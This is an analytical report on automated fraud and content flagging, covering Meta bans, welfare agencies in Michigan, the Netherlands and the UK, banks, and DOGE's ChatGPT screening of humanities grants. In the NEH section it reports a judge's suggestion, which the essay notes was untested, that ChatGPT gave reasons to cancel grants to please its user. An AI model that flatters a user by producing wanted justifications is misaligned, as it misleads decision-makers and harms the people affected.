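In late 2025, American television stations began reporting on people who had lost their accounts over alleged child sexual exploitation. CBS News' *More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations* reports that dozens of users contacted its Philadelphia station after a first story that November. CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts* and Boston 25 News' *'More than devastating'* report similar complaints elsewhere. The cases differ in how much has been confirmed.

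| Account holder | Outcome when reported | Did Meta admit an error? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland woman who posted about her dogs | Restored after a station contacted Meta | Yes | CBS News |
| Maryland tutor and college student | Both restored after a station contacted Meta | No comment | WMAR-2 News |
| Head of the group JuneteenthNY | Restored after the New York Times intervened | Not reported | Constantin |
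| Maryland high-school student | Still locked out | No | CBS News |
| Massachusetts great-grandmother | Still locked out | No | Boston 25 News |
| Chicago teacher | Appeal denied within minutes | No | CBS News |

Meta admitted a wrongful flag in only the first case, when it apologised and told the family, "We got this wrong." Restoring an account without comment is weaker evidence of a mistake, because Meta might do so to avoid bad publicity. The other cases rest on the users' word. Reporters couldn't see what Meta had flagged, and in several cases neither could the users. A Massachusetts restaurant owner could only guess that the cause was a video praising her staff with the words "love these kids".

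Meta Verified, a paid service that promises direct support, didn't necessarily help. The Chicago teacher and an IT analyst in New Jersey both told CBS News that they signed up and still made no progress. The users in the table who regained their accounts did so through journalists, which also makes appeal figures less reliable. If Meta rejects an appeal and later restores the account because a reporter called, the original ban could still count as correct in figures based on formal appeals.

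Hacking makes some of these cases harder to judge. Hackers had seized the JuneteenthNY accounts before Meta deleted them. If a hacker posts illegal material, the software may correctly flag the post but ban the account's owner, who didn't post it. An appeal that only re-examines the post would then uphold the ban, but one that also checks login records might reverse it. However, making accounts easier to recover can also help thieves. In May 2026, according to Constantin, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts.

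Complaint totals don't measure how many bans were wrong. A petition demanding better appeals had nearly 56,000 signatures at the end of January 2026 and later passed 65,000, but people can sign without having lost an account. The Massachusetts attorney general's database listed more than 300 complaints against Meta in 2025. The Maryland attorney general's office closed 425 complaints about Facebook and Instagram between January 2025 and early March 2026, though not all of them concerned lost accounts. The totals also leave out the many people who lose an account and never sign a petition or write to an attorney general.

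### Which technology made the decision

Many of the banned users blame AI, and Meta has told CBS News that AI is "central to its content review process". These statements don't show whether a particular account was banned by a person, a language model, an older trained classifier or a match with a known image.

Roberts told the New York Times that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. A Chinese summary of the same report, 凤凰网's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), specifies that these were AI tools. If Roberts is right, the bans aren't evidence for or against Meta's new systems, but nobody outside Meta can check which tool made each decision.

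It's equally hard to tell who handles appeals. Constantin reports that Meta planned in March to give AI more power over appeals, while Meta promised in its announcement that people would play a key role in appeals of disabled accounts. Both could be true if people review only some of these appeals. A denial within minutes suggests that nobody read the appeal, but a slower denial could also be automated. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, waited a week before Meta rejected her appeal against a ban for fraud and deception and told her that she couldn't request another review.

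Instagram removed the main account of the No Kings Coalition, an American protest movement against President Trump's policies, during a day of protests on 17 October 2026, just over two weeks before the midterm elections. The page returned after about 90 minutes, but Mint's *Outrage as Meta mistakenly suspends 'No Kings Coalition' Instagram account* reports that organisers did not regain full access until 5:33 pm, about four hours after the account disappeared.

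Meta admitted the error but changed its explanation for it. TheWrap's *No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests* reports that Meta spokesman Andy Stone first blamed very frequent posting, sharing or commenting. A day later he blamed a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the earlier rate. According to The Straits Times' *Meta apologises for 'No Kings' Instagram blackout as organisers demand answers*, Meta's network security systems misclassified this activity as bot traffic. Common Dreams' *'The Public Deserves Answers'* reports that the coalition rejected the explanation and asked Meta for its enforcement logs and for details of any role AI agents had played.

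This was a confirmed wrongful flag by an automated system. But if Stone's second explanation is right, the system reacted to the speed of the requests rather than to anything the coalition wrote, and it may not have used a language model.

The case also offers some support for automated review. The New Republic's *Meta Defends Blocking No Kings' Instagram in the Middle of Event* quotes Stone's claim that an automated re-review found the mistake an hour later and restored the account, which would be a fast correction. Stone didn't explain what the second check examined that the first had not, or whether an ordinary user's account would get a second check.

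In a statement three days later, the Oversight Board (2026) argued that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error. Its co-chairs asked why the account wasn't in cross-check, a programme that lets Meta guarantee that a human will review a case before an important civic group receives a severe penalty. They also criticised Meta for wrongly applying its fraud rules to the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Cross-check could protect accounts like these but would do little for a private tutor in Baltimore. The co-chairs also complained that Meta publishes counts of removed accounts but no measures of how well its enforcement works.

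### Automated tips to investigators

A wrongful flag for child exploitation can have consequences beyond a ban, because American law requires platforms to report suspected cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. In early 2026, during New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta over child safety, investigators complained about the quality of these reports.

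An Arabic account of the testimony, Arab 48's *تقارير الذكاء الاصطناعي من "ميتا" تربك تحقيقات استغلال الأطفال* (2026), names the witness as Benjamin Zwiebel, a special agent on the state's task force for internet crimes against children. He told the court that his team received many tips from Meta but they were often useless. Another, unnamed officer, whose remarks Arab 48 doesn't present as testimony, claimed that tips to his department had doubled between 2024 and 2025, and that the thousands arriving each month often lacked the images, videos or text he needed to investigate.

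CBS News describes the tips as "false", but Arab 48 describes two kinds. Some reports concerned material that wasn't criminal, so they were wrongly flagged. Others pointed to a possible crime but had too little information to identify a suspect. The model may have been right to flag those, even though the police couldn't use them. The officers didn't say how many reports were of each kind, so their evidence can't be used to calculate precision.

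AI may not be the only cause of the increase. A recent law, the REPORT Act, widened companies' duty to report and raised the penalties for not reporting. Some officers suspect that companies now send doubtful cases to be safe. According to Arab 48, NCMEC has no power to remove unusable reports before passing them on, so the police have to sort them.

Meta's total number of reports fell from 13.8 million in 2024 to nearly 11 million in 2025, according to Arab 48 and The Record. One department's tips can double while the worldwide total falls, so these figures don't contradict the officer, but his experience can't be generalized to the whole country. The Record's figures come from an inquiry by Senator Chuck Grassley, which also cites alleged problems with the "consistency and quality" of many of Meta's reports. In its reply to Grassley, Meta acknowledged that police in many countries can receive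 more reports than they can handle.

Automated reports can slow an investigation even when they're accurate. The Decoder's *AI-generated child abuse reports delay investigations* explains that American police need a warrant to open a report unless someone at the company has already reviewed the material, and getting a warrant can take days or weeks. Human review at the platform therefore lets the police act sooner, as well as catching mistakes. Meta has people check some of the material before reporting it, but the share isn't public.

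Other companies have sent even less useful reports. In 2025, NCMEC received 1.1 million reports from Amazon AI Services that contained no actionable information. None included a location or a suspect (Washington Times, 2026). Across all companies, NCMEC received 21.3 million reports that year and escalated more than 53,000, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. Many of the others may have been correct, but useless reports make the urgent ones harder to find.

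### European counts of decisions and reversals

The European Commission's database covers many more platforms, and the figures given earlier imply about 9 million fully automated moderation decisions a day. The platforms' entries don't show whether those decisions were right, and the database leaves out posts that platforms wrongly left up, so it can't be used to calculate precision or recall.

Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in the first two years of the EU's rules. If they made 21 million decisions a day throughout, they reversed about 0.3% of them. This figure is rough because the daily number changes, and like the bank's share of overturned flags, it isn't an error rate. Calculating the share of appeals that succeed would require the number of appeals.

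EU law also lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. Since its reviewers don't work for the platform, their verdict on a particular ban should be more trustworthy than the platform's own. But the body's overturn rate covers only users who knew about the body and thought an appeal was worth the trouble. The rate also depends on procedure, since a body that rules for the user whenever a platform fails to send evidence will overturn many decisions without judging the content.

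A random sample would avoid these problems. If outside reviewers with access to the platform's evidence checked 3,000 randomly chosen bans and found 30 wrongful ones, the estimated rate of wrongful bans would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 1.4%. The reviewers could also record which tool made each decision, to test Meta's claim that its new systems make fewer mistakes than its old ones.

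## Evidence from fraud detection in welfare offices and banks

The best-documented failures of automated fraud detection involve fixed rules, data matching or older statistical models. They show whether anyone at an institution checks a flag, whether payments stop before that check, and how long a correction takes. An office that replaced its old software with a language model could still mishandle flags in the same ways, though these cases can't show how accurate the model would be.

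### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS, which Bridge Michigan says was designed to find fraud without human oversight. MiDAS looked for mismatches between claimants' and employers' records and sent claimants a questionnaire. If they didn't answer, it could find them guilty of fraud.

Michigan's unemployment fraud software flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed some of them and found that the software had been wrong in 93%, though that share may not hold for the rest. Bridge Michigan counted 40,000 wrongly flagged people, which would be about three-quarters of the total if each person had one case. Either figure would mean that most of the accusations were false. The agency couldn't have learned this from the number of fraud findings, which rises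 whether software catches more fraud or makes more mistakes.

Many people had to pay money back. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the agency owed refunds in 13% of the fraud cases it had reversed and had so far refunded $722,093. In many cases the agency had never collected any of the penalty, but people who paid nothing still had a fraud finding against them, in some cases for years.

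Correcting the mistakes took much longer than making them. The 93% figure became public in December 2016, about three years after the first of these flags. The state agreed to extensive reforms in 2017 and was still spending money on the affair in autumn 2022. It later awarded a $78 million contract for a new system, which Bridge Michigan expected would take two years to launch. Michigan Advance has since reported that the agency replaced the old system.

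### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and checks their entitlement afterwards. Strict repayment rules made wrongful flags far more harmful. The authority used a self-learning risk model to choose applications for manual review, and one of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff reviewing high-scoring applications didn't know what had raised the score. Investigators also treated whole groups of parents as suspects because the parents used the same childcare agency, so the model wasn't responsible for every false accusation.

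The authority stopped payments and demanded proof of costs. A parent who couldn't document a small part of the costs might have to repay the benefit for the entire year, often thousands of euros. Officials also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. Tens of thousands of families were harmed, and many fell deep into debt. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

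Objections often failed because parents couldn't find out what they were supposed to have done wrong. The authority might not tell them which document was missing, and it withheld parts of their files. Until October 2019, the highest administrative court also accepted the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, so a parent could prove that she had paid for real childcare and still lose if her paperwork was judged incomplete.

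### British child benefit and travel records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. In 2024 it began suspending payments to parents whose travel records suggested they had moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) investigates what went wrong.

HMRC started with a pilot, sending the Home office, the UK interior ministry, details of a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office identified those who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Its travel records came mainly from data that airlines supply before departure, so they included people who had booked a flight and never boarded. HMRC knew this, and before it contacted anyone, experienced staff searched payroll tax records for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK. HMRC then suspended payments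 to the remaining 3,656 people and found 61% of them ineligible.

When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it dropped the initial payroll check because the experienced staff weren't available and managers thought the check was too complicated for their temporary replacements. The travel search now covered five years instead of one, a change that HMRC hadn't planned and noticed only later. For trips to most European countries, HMRC sent parents a 14-page letter with 73 questions. By October, it had suspended payments to 23,794 people.

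| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

HMRC cleared 527 people in the pilot without stopping their payments, but in the rollout it had already suspended payments to the 5,327 people it later cleared. If it had removed those 5,327 before suspending anyone, about 49% of the suspended claimants would have been ineligible, so the missing check explains only part of the fall from 61%. HMRC attributes the fall to its later decision to let parents confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. The longer search period may also have contributed, because it led HMRC to flag parents for supposed absences before their child was born.

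The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. Other parents had flown out of Belfast, returned through Dublin and crossed the land border, so the records showed them leaving the UK but not coming back. Marks (2026), the head of HMRC, told Parliament that 744 of the 826 people investigated in Northern Ireland were eligible. That is 90%, compared with about 61% across the whole scheme.

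HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not software, had decided to suspend each payment. Human involvement offered little protection because the procedure required staff to suspend payments before asking for evidence.

### How the error rate changed with the date

The first official figures made the scheme look much more accurate than it was. According to The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted*, HMRC initially told Parliament that it had confirmed 3,673 of the 23,794 people as eligible, or 15%. That count included only cases resolved by 31 October. By late July 2026, the number confirmed as eligible had reached about 14,400.

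Percentages based on closed cases were misleading in the other direction. Marks reports that 8% of cases closed by the end of November 2025 were ineligible, compared with 41% of those closed by the end of February 2026. Eligible parents could clear themselves quickly, while HMRC took longer to reach a decision against someone who didn't reply. An evaluation of a new flagging system should therefore follow one batch of flags until nearly all have an outcome.

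The latest figure, 39% ineligible, is also uncertain. HMRC ends payments to people who don't respond, so the ineligible group may include some who were entitled to the money but missed the letter or gave up. The number classed as ineligible fell from about 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July as HMRC reconsidered decisions. But the National Audit Office thinks phone confirmation probably lowered the standard of proof, so some ineligible parents may have kept their benefit.

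The scheme's recall is unknown because HMRC investigated only people whose flight records raised suspicion, even though the pilot started with a random sample. A parent who emigrated by ferry would not have appeared in those records.

Complaints were a poor warning sign, because complaints about child benefit as a whole didn't increase even though phone calls did. Weekly calls rose from 4% of open enquiries in mid-September to 19% in early November. HMRC also pointed to its low compensation bill, which was £3,200 for 51 people by April 2026, or about £63 each. But that bill covers only the people who obtained compensation, so it doesn't measure how many suffered hardship. HMRC couldn't tell the auditors how long, on average, eligible parents had waited for their payments to resume.

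The checks did find thousands of people who weren't entitled to child benefit. HMRC estimates that the checks saved £60 million, though it had expected £128 million in the first year. Since March 2026 it has restored the initial payroll check and given parents a month to respond before suspending payments. In nearly half of the first 650 cases closed under the new process, the claimant was ineligible. But HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by then, and given the earlier swing from 8% to 41%, those 650 may not be representative of the rest.

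### The UK model for benefit advances

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a trained model to look for fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public transparency record, says the model learned from the outcomes of past requests. The model could therefore have learned the mistakes of the officials who decided those requests.

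DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), describes better safeguards than HMRC's. The model sends high-risk requests to an employee, who isn't shown the score or told that a model made the referral. DWP mixes in some low-risk requests, which helps it look for fraud the model missed and makes it harder for employees to assume that every case is suspicious. When an employee approves a flagged request, the median delay is one day, which does much less harm than stopping a payment for weeks.

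DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. Its precision also depends on how common fraud is. If 2% of the sampled requests were fraudulent, about 6% of the model's flags would be correct, and if 20% were fraudulent, 58% would be. DWP describes the sample as containing high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means that it samples both groups at the same rate, because the ratio could not exceed 2 if half the sample were high-risk.

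The direct savings are small. Schofield (2025), then the department's top official, told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that the model had saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25. Schofield credited the department's wider controls with preventing much more fraud. He estimated that fraud in advances had cost between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22 and between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25. Those ranges overlap, so the estimates don't establish that fraud fell. DWP had no formal programme of random checks to measure the rate exactly.

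### What DWP's fairness analysis measures

DWP compares how often the model flags different groups and how often staff then reject the flagged requests.

| Group | Chance of a flag | Share of flags that staff upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24, compared with 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 55–65, compared with 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals, compared with UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
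| People reporting an illness, compared with others | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

The results for ages 55 to 65 are the clearest sign of a problem, because the model flagged these people far more often than those aged 35 to 44 and was right less often when it did. Suppose it flags 20 of every 1,000 people aged 35 to 44 and half of those flags are correct. At the published ratios, it would flag 56 of every 1,000 people aged 55 to 65, and 40 of those flags would be wrong, four times as many as in the younger group. People over 65 were 49 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

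The model's flags on UK and non-UK nationals were about equally likely to be upheld, but an innocent non-UK national would be more than twice as likely as an innocent UK national to face a check. If the model flags 20 of every 1,000 UK nationals, 10 of them wrongly, it would flag about 45 of every 1,000 non-UK nationals, 23 of them wrongly. Higher rates of fraud among certain claims could produce this pattern, and DWP notes that fraudsters may lie about their circumstances. The analysis also counts a flag as correct whenever an employee rejects the request, so prejudice in those decisions would make the model look more accurate.

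The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of European citizens in the UK, looked into the concerns about nationality. It closed the matter without further action after assurances that nationality wasn't a risk factor in the model, according to its publication *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). But a model that leaves out nationality can still produce unequal results, because other details of a claim can be correlated with it.

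DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" but promised to retrain the model. Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could test, since too few flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, an internal analysis from February 2024 had found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of that analysis only through a freedom of information request.

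Basic figures are still hard to get. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year and what share had been upheld. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that DWP doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. That statement can be true even though a model flags requests for advances, because an employee reviews the flagged requests first. Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* reports that only 11 of the 125 entries in the government's public register of algorithms mentioned fraud in February 2026.

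DWP is also testing a model that would choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites researchers who found that only 21% of such reviews identify a payment error. A model that can't beat that rate would put claimants through just as many unnecessary reviews as the current method.

### Why Amsterdam stopped its pilot

Amsterdam tried to deal with bias in its welfare fraud model, Smart Check, before putting it into use. The model selected new welfare applications for closer investigation. The city chose a type of model that its staff could inspect and left nationality out of the inputs. It also consulted outside experts and a council representing welfare recipients, and the council objected to the project.

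In early tests, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers changed the weight of different cases in the training data, and the gap narrowed. But when the city tried the model on live applications in 2023, the bias shifted, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did without being better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project.

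Correcting the model's bias on old cases did not make it fair on new ones. Similarly, a correction to a language model's confidence can fail when the task changes. The pilot was still worthwhile, because the city compared the model with its caseworkers and acted on the result. HMRC's pilot also gave encouraging results, but HMRC then removed one of the safeguards that had helped produce them.

### From a bank alert to a closed account

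Welfare offices also get flags from banks. In October 2026 DWP began requiring banks to identify benefit recipients whose accounts suggest that they have too much in savings or have stayed abroad too long. DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* cautions that "A flag does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing", a rule that the child benefit checks should have followed.

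To detect money laundering, a bank first uses software to compare each of its customers' transactions with a set of rules or give it a risk score. A large cash deposit or a rapid series of transfers might produce an alert. An analyst then checks the customer's file and recent payments, and either closes the alert or passes it to an investigator, who may ask the customer where the money came from.

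If the investigator still finds the activity suspicious, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to a government financial intelligence unit. The bank needs only suspicion, not proof, to file the report, which includes a written account of what happened and why it looks wrong. The bank must keep the report secret from the customer. It decides separately whether to close the account. Filing a report doesn't normally oblige it to do so, but it may decide that a customer with several reports isn't worth keeping.

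Most alerts lead to no further action. In the test of money laundering alerts described earlier, only 18% of those generated by the rules deserved escalation, and even fewer may have involved actual money laundering. A bank can't tell how many did from its own figures either. If 1,000 alerts lead to 50 reports, the bank knows that its staff found 5% of the alerts suspicious, but not how many of the 50 customers had laundered money.

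### Language models that clear alerts or draft reports

A bank could use a language model to draft the report or to close alerts that look harmless. Drafting is easier to supervise, because an investigator has already examined the case and can compare each sentence with the records. But the model may invent a detail or leave out an innocent explanation, and a hurried investigator may approve the text. A study that measures only how much time the model saves would miss these errors.

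Letting a language model close alerts is riskier, because an analyst may never look at the closed cases. Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts, of which 1,800 deserve escalation. The model closes 6,000 of them, including 120 that deserved escalation. Analysts now have 60% fewer alerts to review, and the share that deserve escalation rises from 18% to 42%. The vendor could truthfully advertise both results without mentioning the 120 missed cases.

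A proper evaluation would have analysts check a random sample of the closed alerts without seeing the model's verdicts. This is much more practical than looking for missed frauds among ordinary payments, because errors are less rare among closed alerts. In the example, 2% of the closed alerts were suspicious, so a sample of 300 would contain about six. The evaluation should also compare the model with the bank's analysts and with a conventional classifier. In the money laundering test, a conventional classifier did better than a language model that saw only the alert.

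Even this would measure only agreement with analysts, because financial intelligence units seldom tell banks whether their reports were right. The units keep reports in databases that investigators may search years later. If a bank hears nothing, it may be because the customer is innocent, the police lack the time to investigate, or an investigation is under way in secret.

Closed alerts can leave even less evidence. In October 2025, American regulators clarified that the law doesn't require banks to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. This saves work on thousands of harmless cases, but if a bank doesn't record why a language model closed an alert, it will struggle to investigate the model's mistakes. A new alert might bring the customer back to an analyst's attention, unless the model treats the earlier closure as a sign that the customer's behaviour is normal.

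When a bank closes an account, it also loses evidence, because it no longer sees the customer's later payments. Those payments might have shown that a suspicious transfer was the deposit on a house.

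## Two US government screenings reconstructed from records

Outsiders seldom see the individual results of a welfare office's or a bank's software, but for two US government screenings in 2025 they can read the prompts, some of the language model's answers and part of what officials did with them. Both were projects of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump created in January 2025 and that Elon Musk ran at the time. DOGE used ChatGPT to look for humanities grants to cancel, and a lawsuit forced the government to hand over the records. A DOGE engineer also screened contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), and a source gave his code to reporters.

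### How DOGE screened the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. Expert panels normally assess each application, then staff and a council of private citizens make recommendations, and the agency's chair decides. NEH almost never terminates a grant after awarding it. One senior official could recall only "a couple" of terminations in about two decades.

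More than 1,400 grant holders received cancellation letters in the first three days of April 2025. Judge Colleen McMahon reconstructed what had happened from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. Her ruling of 7 May 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, decided *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* and a related case.

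NEH's own staff did the first round of screening. Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), "environmental justice" and "gender ideology". The staff rated the connection of each grant awarded since January 2021 with these subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable ("N/A").

On 12 March, two members of DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Neither had any experience in government, grant administration or judging humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He admitted these labels were subjective.

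Fox then gave ChatGPT 1,162 descriptions of grants that staff had rated N/A, according to a list of court exhibits published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs. His prompt read, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a reply of under 120 characters, starting with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. Fox didn't define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read any applications or looked at any project websites.

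The words "at all" set a very low threshold, because almost any project about people has some connection with diversity. The required format also made ChatGPT give its verdict before its reason, so unless it worked through the question before replying, the explanation could only justify an answer it had already given. The limit of 120 characters, or about 20 words, left no room to weigh anything in the reply.

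ACLS reports that Fox marked every grant the staff had flagged as at risk as DEI. ChatGPT examined the grants that the staff had cleared, so it could add grants to the list but not remove any. If 1,000 grants had nothing to do with DEI, and the staff wrongly flagged 5% of them and ChatGPT wrongly flagged 20% of the rest, together they would flag 240, nearly five times the 50 flagged by the staff alone. A second check meant to protect grant holders would have re-examined the flagged grants instead.

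### The acting chair's objection

Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair, received lists that gave each grant a yes or no and a short "DEI Rationale". Nobody told him that ChatGPT had produced any of these answers or rationales, and he later testified that he didn't consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that grants should keep their funding if the rationale showed no DEI component. But he added, "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

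Experiments on automation bias test whether a reviewer notices a bad verdict. McDonald noticed that some of the rationales were inadequate, though he didn't know a machine had written them. He had the legal authority to decide, but in practice he couldn't overrule DOGE.

Fox sent most of the letters on 2 April, and DOGE typed McDonald's name at the bottom. One version told grant holders that their grant no longer served the agency's priorities and failed to comply with its terms. It mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so recipients could not know which verdict to dispute. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor writing a book about a 1962 temple theft, lost a $60,000 grant four weeks before it was due to start. According to her complaint, NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job to do the work.

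### What ChatGPT counted as DEI

Some of ChatGPT's answers were wrong under almost any definition of DEI. One grant supported a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to change their building codes and waste programmes. ChatGPT answered yes, explained that the industry had influenced local officials, and added "#DEI". Another paid to digitise old medical books with movable paper flaps so that readers could use the flaps on screen. ChatGPT answered yes because the project was "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". McDonald testified that this mischaracterised the grant.

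Other verdicts depended on what DEI meant. ChatGPT said yes to a project to digitise African-American newspapers from California, because it would preserve "underrepresented voices". McDonald didn't think this was DEI, but yes is a reasonable answer if the question is whether the project relates "at all" to diversity. The same is true of a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, and perhaps of an anthology of fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union, an example reported in WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). In these cases, the question was mostly at fault. McMahon points out that Congress had specifically told NEH to support work on the culture of minorities, so DOGE was treating part of the agency's purpose as a reason to cancel grants.

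McMahon also suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. That's possible, but nobody tested it. The words "at all" in the prompt could have produced many of the same answers even if ChatGPT wasn't trying to please him. Researchers could run the 1,162 descriptions again with a neutral question, such as whether promoting DEI is a project's main purpose, and count how many verdicts change. They would also need to rerun the original prompt, since some answers might change even with the same wording.

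The exhibit list gives the number of descriptions that Fox submitted but not the number of yes answers. Even an exact count of yes answers wouldn't show how many grants ChatGPT caused DOGE to cancel. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists for cancellation and spared only about 40 of those awarded under President Biden. If each description was for a different grant, at least 315 of the listed grants never went through Fox's prompt. DOGE could also cancel a grant after ChatGPT answered no. Adam Wolfson, another NEH leader, testified that DOGE came to target any grant that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not it concerned DEI.

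About 97% of the grants went on the cancellation lists, so ChatGPT did little to separate the grants DOGE would cancel from those it would keep. It may have served mainly to provide a written reason for cancelling grants that staff had cleared.

### Why the government couldn't blame ChatGPT

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. First, she found that cancelling grants because of their association with DEI violated the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech, and called it "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination". Second, she found a breach of the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. According to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026), she wrote that DOGE had "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics. Third, she found that DOGE had no legal authority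 over the grants. Congress had given that authority to NEH's chair, and the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's role was only advisory.

The government argued that if anyone had classified the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". She replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that using it didn't excuse unconstitutional conduct.

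Her reasoning is hard to fault. Fox chose the question, left its main term undefined and put the answers into the lists. If responsibility had still shifted to ChatGPT, an agency could escape constitutional limits by giving a model a vague enough prompt.

ChatGPT's strange answers show how careless the screening was, but the ruling doesn't depend on how often ChatGPT was wrong, and McMahon didn't calculate an error rate. The cancellations would have been just as unlawful if every "yes" had been correct, because DOGE would still have lacked authority and would have picked out disfavoured viewpoints more accurately.

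She also did not decide the claim most relevant to other uses of language models. The plaintiffs had argued under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on how federal agencies make decisions, that it was arbitrary to cancel grants in bulk without considering each one. Recent interim orders from the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether her court could hear such a claim about grants, and the plaintiffs would have gained nothing more by winning it. The case therefore doesn't settle whether an agency with the authority to cancel a grant and a lawful criterion for doing so may rely on a chatbot's one-line answer.

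### Payments and appeals

The grant holders won but did not get their money immediately. An earlier injunction had suspended the cancellations and stopped NEH from spending the money on anything else. But The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation and a plaintiff, told members that NEH refused to release more funds while the case was pending. The final order required the government to withdraw its letters but not to pay at once, according to The Spokesman-Review. It also barred the government from reallocating the more than $100 million involved, as the law firm Feldesman explains in *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026). McMahon noted that anyone seeking an order for payment might have to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract claims against the government.

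By 30 June 2026, almost 15 months after the cancellations, NEH was offering to restore the grants, according to Times Higher Education's *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (2026). It's unclear how much NEH has since paid, or whether the government has appealed. In May, ACLS (2026) described an appeal by the plaintiffs, but it concerned the closure of NEH offices and programmes, not the cancelled grants.

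### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

The VA runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and it relies on outside companies for services ranging from research support to equipment maintenance. In February 2025, Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. That June, the news organisation ProPublica reported on how DOGE used a language model to help with the VA's review.

Sahil Lavingia, the engineer who built the tool, had nearly 15 years' experience in software and business but none in government or health care, and no formal training in AI. He started on 17 March and finished a first version the next day, using AI to help write the code. He told ProPublica that the deadline was too short to review the contracts by hand. The VA said there were 76,000. If each took an hour to review, the work would take about 475 people, or 0.1% of the VA's workforce, a month full-time.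 Organising this at short notice would be hard, particularly as few employees would have the right expertise, but it isn't obviously impossible.

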